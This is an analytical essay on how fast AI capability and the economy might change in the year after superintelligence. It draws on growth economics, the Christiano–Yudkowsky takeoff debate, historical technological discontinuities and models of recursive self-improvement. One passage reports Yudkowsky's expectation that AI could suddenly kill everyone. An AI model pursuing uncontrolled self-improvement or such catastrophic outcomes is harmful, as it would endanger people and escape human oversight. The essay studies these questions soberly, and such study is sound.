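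The economist Michael Kremer offered a reason for the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. In the simplest version, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a population ten times as large has ten times the growth rate. The population would then become infinite by a finite date, which is the vertical line described earlier.

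Kremer found that the growth rate had risen with population over most of the past million years. He also used a natural experiment, the rising seas that cut several regions off from one another when the ice sheets melted about 10,000 years ago. By 1500 the largest region, the Old World, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island the inhabitants had died out. This order fits Kremer's mechanism, though there were only five regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

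David Roodman fitted a related model, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) gives a central projection of infinite output around 2047. Roodman took this as a hint that the world economy is less stable over the long run than it has looked lately, not as a literal forecast.

Growth has stopped following this pattern. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, largely because people had fewer children as they became richer. Extra wealth no longer led to proportionally more people to have ideas. In the most advanced economies, growth has been steady instead. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870, while electricity, cars, computers and the internet arrived. This is the "same exponential" that Karpathy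 found when he looked for computers in the GDP figures.

So the first step of the historical argument is roughly true of the richest countries over the past 150 years if change means dollars of income, but much more doubtful if it means how people live. The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed life more than anything since. A typical American home in 1870 had no electricity, running water, indoor toilet, telephone or car. A typical home in 1970 had all of these, and someone from today could live in it without much trouble. Life expectancy rose over the same century from about 45 years to just over 70. In Gordon's view, progress after 1970 came mostly in entertainment, communication and computing.

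Each decade can add more income than the last and still make less difference to people's lives, because the first tap in a house matters more than a second bathroom. If income per person was 100 in 1870 and grew steadily at 2% a year, it would have reached about 725 in 1970 and 1,600 in 2010. The last forty years would have added 875, more than the whole century before them, yet by Gordon's account they changed daily life less.

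GDP leaves out much of what the internet provides for free, but Gordon's answer was that older statistics left out even more, since they never captured the full value of clean water or of a child's survival. His book was published before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show what AI will do. But if the decades before 2016 were relatively quiet, as it argues, the ease with which people got through them is poor evidence that they would barely notice a year of much faster change.

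### What kept growth steady

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection to the argument in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman had written that being close to superintelligence felt much less weird than it should. Mowshowitz replies that this is "how exponentials work", because being close to superintelligence changes little and the world becomes strange when people have built it. Altman also reassured readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz responds that people did that in 1000 BC too, so it is a very low bar for "not wildly different".

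Mowshowitz's main objection is to Altman's expectation that people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. People adapted to earlier machines by moving to work that the machines couldn't do, but he points out that a superintelligence could do the new work as well. This seems right, and it makes past adaptation a poor guide to a world in which AI does everything better. It doesn't establish how quickly that world would arrive.

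The best case for a gentle first year is that new technologies have usually spread slowly, a delay that Altman's smooth curve doesn't capture. *The Gentle Singularity* came out when many people were worried about jobs, and *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats it as partly an attempt to calm them. The commentary is still sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis because of this slow spread, much as Karpathy is. But since that history is about adoption, it supports expecting slow change in output and daily life, and has much less bearing on how fast discoveries would come.

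For discoveries, it matters more why progress was so steady. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists measured research productivity in various fields by dividing each field's growth rate by the number of researchers who worked to produce it. Productivity has been falling in almost every field they studied, including farming and medical research. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. According to Fisher and Severini, the productivity of research as a whole may halve about every 13 years.

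If so, the number of researchers has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant. Progress looked smooth because the number of researchers happened to grow fast enough to make up for each one achieving less, though no law of technology guaranteed that it would.

Fisher and Severini present the falling productivity of research as a problem for people who expect AI to transform the world. It is a problem for anyone who expects each discovery to make the next one easier, but it also implies that growth depends heavily on the number of researchers. The number of human researchers grows slowly because somebody has to raise them, educate them for twenty years or more, and pay them. A company that owns a capable AI system can run as many copies as it has chips for. This would restore the loop that Kremer described, because money would buy more machine researchers even though it had stopped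 producing more human ones.

Suppose AI raised the effective number of researchers tenfold in a single year. At one doubling every 13 years, the same increase would have taken 43 years. If only researchers mattered, the pace of discovery would at first rise tenfold too, then fall back as ideas became harder to find, unless the number of AI researchers kept rising fast enough to compensate. Experiments, equipment and computing power also matter, so the real effect would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The record of steady growth since 1870 doesn't show how much smaller, because the number of researchers never rose tenfold in a year during that period.

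## Can progress stay smooth and still change the world in a year?

A tenfold rise in research effort need not happen overnight. AI could take over a little more of the work each month, and the pace of discovery could climb without a break at any point. People often hear "smooth" as "slow", but smooth progress can be extremely fast. Suppose an economy starts with an output of 100 and its growth rate doubles every year:

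| Year | Growth | Output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 102 |
| 2 | 4% | 106 |
| 3 | 8% | 115 |
| 4 | 16% | 133 |
| 5 | 32% | 175 |
| 6 | 64% | 288 |

Output never jumps, and anyone who had noticed the pattern by the third year could have predicted the sixth. Yet the sixth year adds more output than the whole economy produced in a year at the start. The same growth would have taken 25 years at the original 2% rate, but about 21 months at the previous year's 32%, so it looks less dramatic to someone who compares it only with the year before.

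Progress can be smooth and still very fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Everest, which is steep even though no spot on it is much higher than the spot a millimetre away. Alexander was describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the chance of that taking less than a year at about 25% for cognitive work, if AGI arrives this century.

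### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell gradual change from sudden change. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. World output currently grows by about 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So Christiano expects growth to go far outside historical experience before output doubles in a single year.

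The economy in the table passes this test. Its output more than doubles from the third year to the sixth, before the first one-year doubling in the seventh, when growth reaches 128%. An economy whose growth rate tripled every year would fail, even though its growth follows just as regular a pattern, because the test measures how quickly growth picks up. After four years of growth at 2%, 6%, 18% and 54%, its output would stand at 196, just short of double, and in the fifth year it would grow by 162%.

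Christiano calls the version that passes "slow takeoff", a confusing name for an economy whose growth rate rises from 2% to 64% in five years. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that "slow" here means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well be over sooner.

Christiano expects the stage in between mainly because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, and they use it if it is worth having. If someone can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have raised half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. For the same reason, he expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is great at it, so the speedup should build up over years.

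### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021 and then argued with its author, Paul Christiano, in a chat. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they agree that weaker versions come first but disagree about how much earlier they come and how much they can do.

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison for self-improving AI is the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold, going from mediocre to great in perhaps a month, or even an hour.

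Alexander questions the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), his account of the debate. He argues that improvements don't decay as a population of neutrons does, so any AI that keeps finding improvements is in some sense already past the critical threshold, and the open question is how fast it improves.

Yudkowsky also points to chimpanzees, which have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He infers that a small change in design can produce a vast range of abilities at once. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or making technology, whereas AI companies try hard to make their systems useful and would find such a change early. This is a good answer to the claim that AI *must* develop as suddenly as human intelligence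 did, but it doesn't rule out the possibility, because companies can only make the improvements they know about.

They also disagree about the economy. Yudkowsky argued that designing a vaccine already takes only a day and getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour would barely affect GDP. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone. If he is right, there may never be a year after agreed superintelligence to describe. But even if everyone survives, rules and habits could keep a huge rise in capability from showing up in the economic statistics.

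Christiano's precedents are economic growth, chess programs, computers and ships. Yudkowsky's are the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Alexander made fun of arguing from such analogies, but Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo is more useful than most of them. He thought AlphaGo looked sudden because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers used to set the records, and that this couldn't happen in an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky replied that inventions often come from a neglected part of a big field. The Wright brothers, for example, spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport.

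### What has happened since 2021

The two had trouble finding anything to bet on, because steady growth looks the same whether or not it is about to end in disaster. Still, Christiano made several predictions that people can now check.

Christiano expected investment in AI to grow from roughly $10 billion a year to hundreds of billions and perhaps trillions, and to push up the price of what goes into computers. Yudkowsky said the scenario sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his own view. Christiano was clearly closer, since companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and their demand has made memory chips scarce and expensive.

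He was right that coding assistants would improve gradually, from poor to slightly less poor and so on, but he underestimated the speed. He guessed that income from OpenAI's Codex, then a new coding model, would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. If Codex had earned $10 million in 2022, that growth would have brought it to $80 million in 2025. At the end of 2025, Anthropic said that a single rival product, Claude Code, was selling at a rate of $1 billion a year.

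Yudkowsky looks more accurate on the economy so far. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. That hasn't happened yet, although he didn't say it would by now. They eventually agreed on a bet about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky considered a little more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, close to the deadline. This counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, but the bet was about how soon AI would get there, and smooth progress can also get there early.

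AI has developed roughly as Christiano described, but faster, while the economy has hardly responded. If people agree within the next year or two that superintelligence has arrived, the world will not have had years of 19% growth first. If Christiano's test holds, world output will then not double in the first year, however capable the AI is. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that the test would hold at 69%, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Alexander.

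### How often technology has jumped

Exchanging examples can't show how common jumps are, so the research group AI Impacts went looking for them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers collected famous candidates, asked the public for more and looked for data on each, ending up with 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They chose trends where they suspected jumps, so their figures are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

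Each jump was measured by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a machine's score was 600 five years ago and had been rising by two points a year, and a new model now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-point gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress.

By this measure 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. Many of these came from patchy data, though, and the researchers separated out the cases that clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events passed that test with a jump of at least a century:

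- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second, which replaced it after it failed
- the Paris Gun, which shelled the city from 75 miles away
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the atomic bomb
- the intercontinental missile
- a new type of superconductor

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) found large, clear jumps in 32% of the trends it examined. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Jumps are much less frequent when counted per year, and the trends in Grace (2020) averaged one large, clear jump each per thousand years. That rate is a historical average, though, and the year after superintelligence would hardly be typical.

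Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 such trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the rest. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none, but three is a tiny sample. If AI follows the same pattern, a score on one benchmark is more likely to jump than the general usefulness of AI systems.

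Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the growth rate. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the new material and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. But progress can also slow after a jump. Egypt's pyramids set height records for about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

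The size of a jump in a trend is a poor guide to a technology's importance. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size, but it lost money for years because its owners never filled its holds. (The 400-year figure depends on the curve used. Ship sizes had been accelerating, and against an accelerating trend the jump is only 11 or 13 years.) Penicillin transformed medicine and was much easier to take than earlier drugs, but it did not break the trend in US syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast.

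AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rates the chance of a jump as low by default. It finds the arguments that AGI is an exception unconvincing, though it doesn't decisively reject them. That judgement was based on only about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress. The later count was much higher, and Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she used to think.

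### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the strongest example for Yudkowsky's side. Over about a thousand years, chemists raised the power of explosives by weight from roughly half that of TNT to about twice. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. At the old pace of one quadrupling per thousand years, that increase would have taken more than five thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the figure at about seven thousand years.

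AI Impacts thinks the size of the jump in explosive power had more to do with the energy source than with the chain reaction, since nuclear reactions release enormously more energy than chemical ones. A chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't, which helps to explain why nobody built a feeble atomic bomb first. If this is right, an AI that crossed a threshold in self-improvement would not leap thousands of years ahead unless there was also a large store of untapped ability beyond that threshold.

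There is no sign, however, that the first atomic bombs brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if you spread the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough, because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

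By the summer of 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States had only nine atomic bombs. Together they had less explosive power than the conventional bombs the Allies had dropped on Germany. So even after one of the largest technological jumps on record, the first year depended mostly on how many bombs the factories could make. Generals and diplomats had to rethink their whole approach immediately, but the explosives used in mining and quarrying did not change.

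### Good enough to do without people

Gradual improvement can also produce a sudden effect. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Planes then improved steadily, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. In 1919 a converted bomber did it about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that some such jumps were predictable. A missile must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean, so anyone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted a leap.

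AI could have a similar effect when it becomes able to do a whole job without a person. Suppose only human time limits a team's output, and AI does 90% of the work. Each person then gets ten times as much done. If the AI's share rises by one percentage point a month, output reaches twenty times the original after five months and a hundred times after nine. A month later the work no longer needs people, and output depends on how many computers the company can run.

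Christiano would say that there is no sudden jump at the end because most of the gain has already arrived by then. He is right that the last step isn't the only one that matters. But the AI improved by one point every month, and anyone who watched only that steady improvement would have badly underestimated the final half-year. In practice, other limits, such as experiments and equipment, would slow the gains well before they reached a hundredfold.

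The harder problem is that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The writer Gwern Branwen made a related objection to relying on smooth graphs of how well language models predict text. The scores had improved steadily, but nobody could tell from them in advance at which score a model would become useful. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict jobs and revenue instead, which is fair, but those figures move only after the threshold has passed.

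Secrecy can make a smooth process look even more abrupt. AlphaGo may well have improved step by step inside DeepMind, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, but the public saw a machine suddenly beat a champion.

### Could anyone tell the difference?

Noah Smith doubts that anyone could tell an explosion from the progress already under way, because that progress is so fast. In November 2026 he argued on his blog Noahpinion that even at its present rate of improvement, AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and that robots will probably follow. It isn't obvious to him that an explosion would be more dangerous than this.

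Most people probably couldn't tell whether progress had accelerated. A capability index that keeps doubling every year would go from 200 on the agreed date to 800 in two years. In a modest explosion, it might get there in one. Either way, people would spend the year hearing that AI had solved problems nobody could solve before, and they couldn't see the other scenario for comparison. Many tests wouldn't help, because a system that scores 100% can't score any higher. Researchers would need a measure that still had room to rise and a reliable record of the earlier trend.

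Smith's argument is weaker on whether the difference between the two worlds matters. A regulator that needs eighteen months to assess a new kind of system would finish six months before the index reached 800 in the steady world, but six months after it did in the other.

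## Would a superintelligence speed up the research that improves it?

Whether a capability index takes one year or two to climb from 200 to 800 depends largely on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. A superintelligence would, by definition, do AI research better than the best human researchers, so it would almost certainly speed up that research at first. It is harder to predict whether the speedup would then grow, as each improvement accelerated the next, or fade as the easy improvements ran out.

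### The growth equation

Most of the formal work on this starts from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability, A, rises. The constant k sets the pace at the start, and the exponent r determines how that pace changes as capability grows. Suppose A doubles. If r is 1, the rate doubles too, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If r is 0.5, the rate rises by only 41%, so percentage growth slows down. If r is 1.5, the rate nearly triples and percentage growth speeds up.

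You can find the level of A at any time by adding up how long each small gain takes. Starting from A = 1, the answer for any r other than 1 is

A = [1 + (1 − r) × k × t]^(1/(1 − r))

where t is the time in years. When r is above 1, the number in square brackets shrinks as time passes and reaches zero when t = 1/((r − 1) × k). The exponent outside the brackets is negative, so A is infinite at that moment. This happens for any r above 1, but it can take a long time. With k at 0.693, an r of 1.01 would take 144 years.

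To see where r comes from, Ord goes back to a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers. Twice as many people working at the same time don't achieve twice as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. λ (lambda) is 1 if there is no duplication, and smaller the more there is. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, and β (beta) is larger the faster that happens. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows in percentage terms.

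Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A measure how much work an AI system gets out of each chip. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. L rises in step with A, so the two exponents add up:

r = 1 + λ − β

The loop therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.25. Each time AI becomes twice as efficient, the doubled workforce achieves 68% more. That output is then reduced by 29% because new ideas are harder to find, so percentage growth is about 19% faster overall. If the values of λ and β are swapped, r is 0.75 and growth slows.

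If a superintelligence speeds up the research that improves it, progress can keep accelerating even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as Bloom and his co-authors found in most fields they studied.

Ord notes that the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, but the AI systems doing the research never get any cleverer. Real AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and a thousand competent researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Ord therefore considers the model something of a lower bound.

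### What one year would show

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.693, which makes A double every year when r is 1:

| r | After one year | After two years | After one year if k is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | no finite value |

An r of 0.5 and an r of 1.5 lead to completely different futures, but after one year the results differ by less than 30%. Anyone trying to tell them apart would have to rely on rough, noisy benchmarks. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether growth will go to infinity, because returns could change later.

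With k ten times larger, one year brings what would otherwise have taken ten. If r is 1.5, capability then reaches infinity after about three and a half months, so something outside the equation would have to stop it before then. If r is 0.5, the growth rate starts falling on the first day and drops from ten times its old value to just over twice by the end of the year. Capability still rises 20-fold, which is more than four doublings in a year that would normally have brought one. So there could be a very sharp break from the earlier trend even if AI research has diminishing returns.

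For the first twelve months, then, the size of the initial speedup can matter more than whether the loop sustains itself. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate in October 2026, much less than a tenfold speedup. Doubling k would bring the table's two-year figures forward to the end of the first year. That would be enough to tell an r of 1.5 from the others, though people could still dispute the difference between 2.9 and 4.0.

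### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also uses r, but to mean the number of times AI software doubles in quality whenever the total research behind it doubles. A clearer name for this is the return on research. In the symbols above, it equals λ/β.

The return, λ/β, is above 1 exactly when the exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above 1, but their values can otherwise differ. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, a return of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.5, and a return of 0.5 corresponds to an exponent of 0, or linear growth.

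Forethought illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two such researchers. Ideas then get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If each takes three times as many (two, six, then eighteen), the waits are two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. If each takes only 50% more, the waits are two months, one and a half months, a little over one month and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

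Forethought based its estimate of the real return mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought raised its best guess to about 1 to 4 because these estimates leave out new abilities and some improvements that multiply each other's effects. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers gained computing power every year, while the scenario assumes no such growth.

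The final range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so it hardly favours an explosion over a fizzle. The estimate also depends on what counts as research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that under steady growth, the return equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year, at least in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- or threefold a year, while the number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, like staff, the return is 1.2 and AI could take off. If it grew as fast as the number of chips, the return is 0.9 and the loop fizzles.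 Another estimate cited in the paper is that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole of training, which would put the return at 1.9 even with the faster growth in effort.

Estimates of the return are often above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that these estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would help more than further analysis of old figures.

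Even better historical data would reveal only the ratio of λ to β, and would still come from a time when research teams grew gradually. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the difficulty of splitting work among many researchers may matter much more if their number suddenly multiplies. If a laboratory went from a thousand researchers to a million in a month, many of them would have to wait for somebody else's result.

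Suppose, despite all this, that Forethought's model is right and that AI software doubles in the first month after research is fully automatic. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so software doubles five times in about 300 days, a 32-fold improvement. Forethought thinks this is roughly comparable to the current yearly progress of leading AI systems from all sources, including more and better chips. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so even an unlimited number of doublings would take only about 82 days. Physical limits would reduce the return long before then, but nobody knows how far above the first superintelligent systems those limits lie.

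### How long one round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so every insight immediately makes the AI researchers slightly better. In practice they improve in steps. A laboratory trains a model, uses it to help with research, and then uses the results to train another. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and his paper's main result describes what happens when this time can't shrink to zero.

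If every round of improvement takes at least a month, a year has at most twelve rounds. Each round raises capability by a finite amount, so capability is finite at the end of the year. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. For example, if capability grows each round by the square of its current level, it becomes enormous but remains finite on every date, whereas the continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

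For A to reach infinity by a finite date, the rounds of improvement have to keep getting shorter, as the waits did in Solomonoff's toy model. Halving their length each time is enough, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters, because if the rounds shrink fast enough, A reaches infinity by a finite date even if it gains only one point per round.

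The pretraining of the most powerful models has typically taken months, which makes generation time important for the first year. Suppose that the first round takes three months and that every round doubles capability:

| Length of each round | Rounds finished in a year | Capability after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Always three months | 4 | ×16 |
| 10% shorter each time | 4 | ×16 |
| Half as long each time, but never under a month | 9 | ×512 |
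| Half as long each time, with no minimum | infinitely many after six months | no finite value |

The rounds in the second row would lead to a vertical line after two and a half years, while those in the first row never would. Yet both rows have completed four rounds by the end of the first year, and the fifth round in the second row finishes about nine days later. Even if training runs got shorter at a plausible rate, the acceleration could easily be too slow to notice within twelve months.

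Forethought expects that companies could shorten these training runs considerably. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. It would have good reason to shorten the run, because in a fast race a model that takes months to train could be out of date before it was ready. Some improvements don't need a new model, such as better instructions or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

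Ord accepts that some loops are very short, such as an AI agent redesigning its own scaffolding in seconds. But scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so improvements to it would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method could take decades. He thinks each of these loops has some minimum time, even for very capable AI.

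He therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential until it reaches some ceiling.

If Ord is right, whether progress visibly accelerates in the first year depends on when people agree that superintelligence exists. If a laboratory automated its research well before then, the growth rate would already have risen, and progress in the year after agreement would be a very steep but straight line on a logarithmic graph. If people agree early, the line would bend upward during that year as the growth rate rose.

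### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a year of dramatic progress. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes his argument that automating AI research is enough to start intense feedback loops, even if robotics and the automation of medicine and law take longer. He thought millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He put that decade of progress at about five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

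That amounts to nearly 17 doublings in a year, or one every 22 days. If the first doubling took a month, as in Forethought's example, a return on research of about 1.07 would be enough. A return of 0.7 would fall short by a factor of well over a thousand. The forecast therefore requires a loop that is at least slightly self-sustaining, unless the initial speedup is even larger.

How much AI's efficiency would improve also depends on how much progress a decade normally brings. Aschenbrenner extended a trend of about half an order of magnitude a year, which compounds to about 100,000-fold over ten years. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found slower progress in pretraining, about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 9,500-fold and 58-fold. So even if AI did ten years' research in one, its efficiency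 might improve by much less than 100,000-fold.

Patel is the most prominent recent convert to this kind of forecast. In December 2025, the laboratories were training models on large numbers of narrow tasks, hoping that a resulting AI researcher would work out how to learn as people do. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thought it absurd that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated researchers for most of a century. Within a year, according to Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he was saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

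His 2026 argument, which Noahpinion quotes at length, compares AI research with mathematics. He thinks both have many undiscovered results within reach of someone with enormous persistence and knowledge of many neighbouring fields. Both also let AI practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check. In areas that allow this, such as programming contests, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

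Patel also roughly estimates how much work these researchers would do. AI already works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop for evenings or weekends, so he concludes that one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much in a week as a human. (A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so the calculation gives 42.) A company could run many of them at once.

The comparison with mathematics works better for some parts of AI research than for others. A computer can check a formal proof without building anything, and it can quickly check whether a new version of a program runs faster. But testing whether a new model design works at the largest scale may require training a very large model, which can take weeks and cost a lot of money. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, for example in making finished models run more efficiently,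 and less in the search for new architectures.

Uneven help could produce "growth spurts." If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress would look explosive for a few months and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

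A related worry is that AI might improve rapidly at AI research but not at much else. Ord points out that recent progress has relied heavily on training with answers that a computer can verify. Without such answers, he thinks, even unlimited computing power might not be enough with today's methods. An agreed superintelligence would already be excellent at nearly all intellectual work, but its further gains could be uneven. Another year of explosive progress in algorithms could make it far cheaper to run and far better at mathematics, but only modestly better at judging a negotiation or planning a city.

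### Are the ideas running out?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. As Noahpinion summarises their argument, AI progress has accelerated, but spending on research has risen so much that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of AI improving AI, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

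This evidence makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because ideas can get harder to find even in a feedback loop that explodes. The rising cost per unit is also hard to interpret without knowing what a unit is worth. If each extra point on an index stands for a doubling of what AI can accomplish, companies could pay 50% more for each point than for the last and still get more for their money. But AI companies have to pay these costs now, and if costs keep rising faster than the benefits, progress will slow unless investors keep spending more.

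Even outside AI, economists disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms now get more patents from a given amount of research, but that their growth has declined after accounting for patents. Patent counts don't measure how good the ideas are, so this doesn't overturn the earlier work by Bloom and his co-authors. If the finding holds up, it suggests that the slowdown lies partly in turning ideas into growth, which would make a burst of discovery more likely but its effect on the economy smaller.

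Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how far the current loop is from sustaining itself. In their model, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. They stress that the data are poor and that this figure has been rising. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold rise in productivity, while sustaining the loop would take a 4-fold rise. Naam thinks the gap is much bigger and that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger.

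An estimate below the threshold means that AI's contribution wouldn't keep progress accelerating if the laboratories stopped adding staff and chips. They are still adding both, and such an estimate is compatible with continued improvement in AI. Lambert (2026) argued against fast takeoff in *Lossy self-improvement* but still expected a year or more of rapid progress at the leading laboratories.

These figures also describe AI that depends on people to choose which ideas to pursue, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to do next. A superintelligence wouldn't need them for that, so the 9% estimate could be accurate today and far too low for the year after superintelligence, if nothing else holds the research back.

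### Enough computers for the experiments?

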